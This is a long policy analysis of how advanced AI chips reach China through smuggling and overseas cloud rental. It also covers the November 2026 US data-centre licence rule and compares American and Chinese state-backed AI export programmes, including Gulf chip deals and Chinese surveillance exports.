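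Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the rate, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

The table below shows how much the detection rate matters. It uses simple division, whereas Epoch's simulation draws thousands of random values for every uncertain input. The middle column divides the full list of allegations by the detection rate. The right-hand column first applies a rough version of Epoch's discounts to the list. It counts three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, less 20 per cent, which leaves about 150,000 H100e to divide by the detection rate.

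| Detection rate | Total from all 282,000 H100e | Total from 150,000 H100e after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are close to Epoch's diversion estimate and to both ends of its interval. Dividing 282,000 by 25 per cent gives a total far above Epoch's because it treats every allegation as true, as the middle column shows. The choice between Epoch's two upper bounds, 60 and 80 per cent, changes only the low end, by about 60,000 H100e. The high end depends on the 10 per cent rate, which is the same in both versions.

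The estimate also depends heavily on the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Without them, the same division at a 25 per cent detection rate gives fewer than 100,000 H100e. The rate would probably need to change too, depending on whether the two schemes had gone undetected or had never happened. Liaw's trial and the Megaspeed investigation could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

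### Two other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate for 2024 alone is about 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy much larger quantities directly from server builders, and re-export some of the chips.

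CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and two may advertise the same servers.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025.

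| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e, from CNAS | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high on its own assumptions, because it counts each of the CNAS chips as one H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, an older chip with less than a third of the H100's computing power. By Epoch AI's conversion, the CNAS figure is 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. The estimates are closer when measured in chips rather than H100e, at 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together and 466,000 for Epoch. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch assumes that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells,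 whereas ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

The overlap between the three intervals is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch took its 2024 assumptions about sellers and volumes from CNAS. All three also rely on the same few press investigations, so if the journalists misjudged the market, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

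The Super Micro indictment alone raised the median estimate for 2025 in ChinaTalk's simulation by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Even a correct total would overstate how useful the chips are to their owners, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how easily other engineers can keep large clusters of it running. The lack of service matters less to a buyer who wants a few servers to run a finished model than to one who wants ten thousand chips to work together for months.

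### Why trade records show so much less

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, looked for individual transactions instead of modelling a total. In a September analysis, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

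The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained around 450 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch's central estimate. The average shipment was worth $268,000, slightly less than one of the eight-chip servers in the Earthmade indictment.

Most of that gap comes from the allegations Epoch counts rather than from its modelling. The allegations on its list amount to 157,000 chips, about 350 times as many as C4ADS found, and Epoch's simulation only triples that number. If the indictments are right, the total is probably far above the one in the trade records, even without the simulation. If just half of Company-1's purchases reached China, that one buyer would account for 40,000 chips.

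The totals in the trade records are far below even the alleged ones, partly because of how C4ADS counts. It includes a chip only if a document names it, and few smugglers would want the chip named. It also counts only shipments through three transit countries, which do not include Singapore or Thailand, so it would miss a chain like the alleged Super Micro one, through a Thai company. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

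The $13.4 million is a minimum for the routes that C4ADS examined, and an unusually solid one because there is a record of each shipment. It does not show the size of the whole trade. Epoch's 282,000 H100e could be too high, because some of the allegations may be false, or too low, because other cases have not surfaced. Prosecutors filed the Earthmade case, for example, five months after Epoch published, and it would add at most 3 per cent to the list.

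### Which countries the chips pass through

Epoch doesn't divide its total by transit country, so there is no good estimate of how many chips went through Malaysia and how many through Singapore. The individual cases give a rough idea. Malaysia features in Gatekeeper, Earthmade, the Florida case, the C4ADS shipments and the most recent discovery, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte says it had all the required permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations.

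Malaysia's frequent appearance may only reflect how many AI servers it imports and how closely investigators have watched it.

The public cases only partly match BIS's list of countries with a high diversion risk. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are on the list and recur in the cases. Indonesia and Brazil are also on it, but none of the cases described here went through either country. BIS may know of cases it hasn't published, or it may be worried about where the trade will move next. Vietnam and India are not on the list, although C4ADS found shipments through both.

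All three estimates cover only AI chips that reached China, not Russia or Iran. CNAS cites a 2023 Nikkei Asia investigation into how American-made chips were reaching Russia, but as a precedent for smuggling into China.

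## How do restricted companies use chips that stay abroad?

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip can rent one in another country and use it over a network. Unlike smuggling, this remote access leaves the chip where the exporter said it would be. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Until November 2026, American rules appeared to allow such rentals. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals to "restricted companies", those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Vanguard USA counts 22 D:5 countries, including Russia and Iran, but the customers in the cases below are all Chinese.

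### What crosses the border

The customer contracts for a number of servers for a fixed period, from hours to years. The operator keeps the machines and handles power, cooling and repairs. The customer's engineers log in from Beijing, copy in their code and training data, start the training run and monitor it. When the run ends, they copy the model weights home.

Training data is far larger than a model's weights. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of video or text over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about three months. Sending a finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes a little over two hours.

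Some companies carry their training data to the chips by hand. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. They had rented about 300 servers, or some 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. The chips never entered China, and the engineers planned to fly home with the trained model.

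### Why the rules on shipping missed it

Export controls traditionally apply when an item moves, and in this case the chips moved only once, lawfully, from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Johor. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The model weights sent back were the customer's own work, and the only American control on weights was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

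The legal restrictions depended heavily on who owned the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to either company.

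The closest existing rule, from October 2023, required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent company, but it didn't say whether a chip rented to a Chinese customer is "for" that customer. According to National Law Review, demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing back to Chinese customers. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a red flag, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* shows that the warning concerned weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, not commercial models such as one for a shopping app.

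BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions to chip export licences. The Carnegie Endowment thinks BIS held back because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. In practice, there were also no licences for chip exports to most of Southeast Asia, so BIS could not have attached conditions there.

BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals. Holland & Knight quotes its examples, which include a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and its advice that anyone in violation should come forward. This position is awkward for BIS because, as WilmerHale points out, it had backed a bill to regulate rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently thinking it needed new powers to do so. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it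 has not become law. A data-centre company challenging the new rule in court would probably start with BIS's earlier support for the bill.

### How much of China's computing power is rented?

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100e available to China in 2026. Its forecast for the end of 2027, made before the November rule, is 2.8 million out of 8.8 million. These figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report on the study. The shares are 22 and 32 per cent, which Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives as a quarter and a third. To reach its totals, the institute added up chips made in China, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It expected remote access to provide 1.8 million of the 4.2 million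 H100e that China would add in 2027, or more than two-fifths.

ChinaTalk has published two estimates of its own.

| Estimate | Rented | Total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e | More than a third |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million H100e | About 6 million H100e | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million H100e | 4.6 million H100e | 22% |
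| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million H100e | 8.8 million H100e | 32% |

ChinaTalk's April figure for rented computing power and its November total are calculated from the shares it published. The three estimates for 2026 are fairly close on rented computing power, at around a million H100e, and differ mainly on the rest of China's computing power. The agreement deserves some caution because in April ChinaTalk named remote access as one of the two largest sources of uncertainty in its count.

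Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models.

According to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch AI's data on large data centres, three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the computing power at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Leases are private, so identifying the tenants is partly guesswork. The count would also miss smaller or less visible sites, such as a ByteDance cluster in Norway that 80,000 Hours mentions.

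Evidence from AI models doesn't settle how their developers got the chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models. Nobody can lawfully export Blackwells to China, so the companies either rented them or used smuggled ones.

### Megaspeed

A data-centre company can rent chips to Chinese customers and also send chips to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company that Nvidia listed as an official cloud partner, of sending chips there. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed has bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. That is three times what the Thai company in the Super Micro case spent on servers.

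US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Eastern Eye. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list.

The central question is whether all the chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres. Missing chips would be suspicious but wouldn't prove smuggling, because they could be in storage or in a building that nobody has counted.

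Eastern Eye, citing the Financial Times, reports that Megaspeed also received financing from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The financing went through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. Financing a data centre is not diversion, and a company that hoped to rent the chips would have an ordinary reason to do it.

BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. By then a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had put the Commerce Department under pressure, but the investigation of Megaspeed was already two years old. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, but prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. Megaspeed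 denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

Experts disagree about how much the listing achieves. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that without it the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, since most come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. For the best chips, at least, Tom's Hardware's argument is stronger, because Megaspeed already needed a licence for them and BIS will now refuse by default. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made chips and networking equipment.

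Adding a company to the Entity List doesn't remove servers that are already running. Malaysia can do more about those servers. Its trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies.

### The data-centre control of November 2026

The new control depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. It takes 759 H100s, or 95 servers, to exceed that limit, but only around 300 of the newer B200s.

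Unlike the five-country licence, the data-centre control doesn't exempt American-owned companies. An American cloud company in Johor therefore needs permission to rent a large cluster to ByteDance, just as a Malaysian one does. For now, the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, but expects BIS to address this.

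An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. On that wording, a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators and use them for separate jobs, but connecting them to train one model would make the sites linked.

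Suppliers must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The control also covers a customer with no Chinese owner if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Without that provision, a Singaporean start-up could rent the cluster to train a model and give the weights to a Chinese company.

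Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, not only certainty. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't give enough information. National Law Review describes a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

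The 2023 requirement still applies, and the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese company. That is 20 per cent of its capacity, well below the "more than half" in BIS's example, but at 31.6 million TPP it is far above the new threshold. If a centre with 1,000 H100s rents out 600, that is 60 per cent of its capacity, but at 9.5 million TPP it is below the new threshold.

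The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the chips must do nothing else. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, because DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chips that rank videos can also train language models. An inspector would need to see what the customer is running to check that the chips are used only for recommendations, but the exemption requires only a report.

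Operators that already rent more than the threshold to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS confirmed the date in guidance on 1 December and said it would review requests case by case. The rule gives no criteria for those decisions and, WilmerHale notes, doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences would lift. Until BIS decides the first applications, nobody can tell whether the rule will end large rentals or allow them to continue under licence.

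### What can 750 H100s train?

If 759 H100s run at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, a reasonable rate for a well-managed run, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are nearly as fast at arithmetic as H100s. A cluster at the 759-chip threshold would need about five months to do the same work.

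The largest training runs are not feasible. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. That is the size at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report their models. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model with a trillion one-byte weights, so the cluster could hold 47 copies and serve many users. It could also adapt an existing model to a new task, or run the small experiments that developers use to decide what to put into a large one. The threshold limits capacity at any one time but not total use, so a customer could run the cluster for years without anyone needing a licence.

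### Is renting safer than selling?

A reasonable argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips instead of buying them is that an operator can cut off a tenant. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. No raid or court order could have recovered that many chips from China. The operator can also see how heavily a customer uses the machines, and the US government may be able to see this too if the machines are in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries.

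That preference weakens the argument, because they avoid the safest kind of rental. In Johor, a company under Malaysian law has the power to disconnect a tenant. If it earns most of its revenue from that tenant, it has a strong reason not to.

Disconnecting a customer that is running a model for the public stops the service at once, but it achieves almost nothing once a customer has finished training a model and sent the weights home. Cutting off access is therefore least effective against training, the use that most worries the US government.

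Rental also gave Chinese companies better chips than they could buy, and more of them. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, as of May 2026 the United States prohibited sales of Blackwells to Chinese customers and reportedly capped H200 licences at 75,000 chips each, but did not limit how many chips a customer could rent, including Blackwells. The choice was therefore often between a modest number of older chips in China and a much larger number of new ones in Malaysia. Renting out an H100 is safer than selling one, but that comparison leaves out the difference in the number and quality of chips.

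The case for rental would be much stronger if limits and identity checks had applied from the start. The November rule adds some of both, and its effect depends on how much rental it stops. Using a model, ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's access to a given level of frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The estimate covers only computing power, and the quality of AI models can improve in other ways.

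Bankers are already reconsidering plans to finance chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, would have used to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The same article reports that Chinese AI companies are looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious Chinese ties. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research, who thinks middlemen may lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The control covers both countries, but enforcing it requires identifying the customer. Industry insiders expect such arrangements to be risky and say it will be hard to find clusters big enough to train a new model.

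## What do the United States and China supply through state-backed programmes?

Governments also help their companies sell AI technology abroad. State backing can include cheap loans, faster export licences, training for the buyer's officials and years of maintenance. It often bundles products, so a ministry can order chips, software and security from one group of suppliers. In return, the supplying government may want investment, diplomatic support or a promise to keep out its rival's equipment, as well as payment.

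In mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment judged that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large numbers. China's state-backed exports have consisted mainly of telecoms networks and surveillance systems, and more recently of AI models that anyone can download.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Companies form a consortium and offer a package with five layers, which Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists as hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The department presumes that a package has enough US content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware, by value, is of US origin. Applicants must name a target country or region and the foreign competitors there. An application is stronger if US support could sway a buyer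 choosing between US and Chinese technology.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the US programme before applications opened in April 2026. By July the Commerce Department had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department named 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM.

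*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will now offer these packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The consortia also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. They don't get a contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

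BIS released its rule on rented computing, which adds a licence requirement for five countries, on the same day the department named the consortia. The new requirement makes a faster licence review more useful in Brazil and Indonesia. The timing is awkward because the Carnegie Endowment had named both countries among the emerging markets where Washington should concentrate its support.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worried that the programme would approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The November list names only sellers, so it can't show whether buyers would have made the same deals without the programme. Better evidence would be a case in which a government had planned to buy Chinese equipment but chose an American package instead.

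### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a non-binding coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It had 24 member countries by the summer of 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. They include the UAE, Qatar, India and Kazakhstan.

Membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips. On 15 November 2026, Singapore and nine other members signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. The declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms that the signatories should cooperate in enforcing their policies on those technologies. The next day, BIS released the new licence requirement, which covers Singapore.

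The United States is giving Panama $50 million for Pax Pass, a coalition logistics platform that will speed up AI-related cargo from members. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) says that the platform will also verify cargo and use AI to assess risk. These checks could help with transshipment in Panama, which has an export control law but no visible licensing process.

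### Chips promised to the Gulf, and chips delivered

The Gulf governments have negotiated chip numbers directly with Washington. An approval sets the maximum number of chips, and the chips can take many months to arrive.

| Buyer | Approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | The equivalent of 81,900 A100s, in two rounds up to September 2025 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 |
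| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no numerical limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | A first batch by May 2026, of unknown size |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Unknown |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Agreed only on 23 November 2026 |
| US companies in Qatar | Up to 200,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Agreed only on 23 November 2026 |

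Microsoft published its figures in November 2025. The same month, the Commerce Department announced the limits for G42 and Humain, the state-backed AI companies of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* also list $20 billion of commercial deals with Saudi Arabia that month, but that total covers many kinds of goods, so we can't tell from it how many chips the kingdom will get. The Qatari numbers come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

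The Emirati ambassador to Washington announced the "first batch" of chips on 8 May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). He presumably meant the first under the new partnership, since Microsoft already had thousands of chips in the country. In August, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported a deployment by another Emirati company. Some of those chips may be in the United States, because the company's expansion includes a data centre there.

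A GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100e. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set a ceiling of about 50,000 H100e over three years for the whole of the UAE. If Qatar buys chips as powerful as the GB300, its 300,000 would equal 750,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If 5 per cent of Qatar's chips went missing, the loss would exceed the ten smaller cases on Epoch's list combined.

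The UAE is also building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first 200 megawatts were nearly ready in May, enough to run about 100,000 chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

### Why the UAE got better terms

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5, which contains America's closest export control partners. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the buyers that can now receive advanced chips without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify automatically. BIS has to approve each commercial recipient by name, a limit that some press reports missed (National Law Review, 2026).

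The upgrade was partly a reward for military help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's support for the American war against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres.

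Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran doesn't show that a country can keep a data centre secure. Democrats in Congress have raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, and in January 2025 he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company the Trump family started. The White House denies any conflict.

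### What G42 gave up, and what it may still have to

G42 used to work closely with Chinese suppliers, running Huawei equipment and holding a stake in ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. The company denied wrongdoing. It dropped the equipment and the stake in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

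Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board. The two companies made security commitments in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement they had worked out with both governments. Approval of the chips in November 2025 depended on a further commitment to run them in a "Regulated Technology Environment". *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports Core42's defence of these arrangements, which cover both the buildings and remote access to the computers.

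The licence-free status of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies or apply to BIS again. BIS didn't define "American company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found export control experts who had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether registering in a US state would be enough. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would give US courts more power over G42's owners, but the UAE would lose control of the company it built to make itself an AI power.

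### The Digital Silk Road and "safe cities"

China's longest-running counterpart is the Digital Silk Road, the technology side of its Belt and Road programme of foreign loans and construction. Officials have promoted it since 2015. It has no single budget or project list, and companies apply the name to undersea cables, mobile networks, data centres and surveillance systems. Chinese state banks finance some of these, while others are ordinary commercial sales.

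A "safe city" is a surveillance package that combines street cameras, a police command centre and software that can recognise faces or number plates. In *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, Hillman and McCalpin (2019) counted 73 agreements between Huawei and customers in 52 countries. The count is only a rough guide because an agreement doesn't always lead to a working system, and other Chinese companies sell similar systems.

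Ecuador's emergency network, ECU-911, is an example of such a deal. Chinese companies, including Huawei, supplied the system, and Chinese loans paid for it while Ecuador was committing much of its oil to China. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the network's camera footage also went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, so the government got a tool for political surveillance along with a service that the public wanted.

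The benefits can be smaller than the seller promises. Huawei credited its system in Kenya with a 46 per cent fall in crime in the areas it covered. Hillman and McCalpin found that Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall, and then a rise.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

China would need to export its own AI chips to match everything an American package includes. Huawei's Ascend is the main candidate, but deliveries in 2025 fell far short of announcements. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend servers by 2026. Her office soon withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but hadn't completed a deal.

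Limited supply was one obstacle to Huawei's chip exports. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that China couldn't even meet its own demand. Buyers also faced a legal risk, because BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. These reports are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what Huawei can export now.

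### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a new international AI body, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China presents the body as a way to share AI with developing countries. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years, and access to a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu.

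The training offer is modest, at about 34 places per year for each of the 29 signatories, and it would be smaller still if China also invites other developing countries. The organisation may matter more as a channel for Chinese open-weight models. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an organisation able to spread these models could also ration them.

### Who buys facial recognition from China?

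The best-known evidence on the surveillance trade is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), which collected international deals for facial-recognition AI and compared the buyers' political systems. An early version counted 201 Chinese export deals and 128 American ones, Wired reported in January 2023.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The economists found no similar pattern among buyers of American AI, or among buyers of other advanced technologies from China. This suggests that these governments weren't simply buying more surveillance technology from every supplier, or more of everything from China.

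They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and that the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

The study doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline. A government facing protests may buy cameras and arrest judges in the same year, and it might have arrested the judges without them. We also can't tell from a count of deals how large each system was or whether the police used it against protesters. The difference between Chinese and American customers could come from what autocrats want, from Chinese prices and loans, or from American companies avoiding certain buyers.

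The evidence of cause and effect is better within China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. They used the weather, which affects protest turnout, to help separate cause from coincidence. A foreign police force with fewer staff and less data might not get the same result.

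### What each supplier asks of the buyer

American conditions are meant mainly to prevent leakage. The agreement with Qatar sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS says it will monitor compliance. The Commerce Department's announcement gives no further detail, so outsiders can't tell how strict these requirements are. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

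G42's special status doesn't override BIS's rules on prohibited uses and users, which, according to Holland & Knight, include the November control on rented computing. So although G42 can receive chips without the usual licence, its suppliers would need one if they knew it was renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The United States is less strict about how the UAE itself uses the technology than about leakage. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. It also lifts several restrictions on American support for the country's drone and missile programmes, and makes it easier for approved buyers to obtain some items that BIS restricts for crime-control reasons. A data centre could therefore do military work while meeting every condition on leakage.

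The conditions China attaches are harder to establish. China's export control law, in force since December 2020, lets officials demand end-use promises for listed goods, but ordinary street cameras generally fall outside the dual-use list. Contracts may also contain terms that are not public. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with foreign governments and found that many barred the borrower from revealing them. China also has less reason to worry about re-export, because few buyers would want to resell a city's camera network and China's main rival already has the technology.

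### Why governments buy from both

Buyers often choose Chinese digital products for their price. The Carnegie Endowment cites estimates that these products can cost 30 to 40 per cent less than those of foreign competitors. Buyers also value control, and running a model on a government's own computers keeps that government's data in the country.

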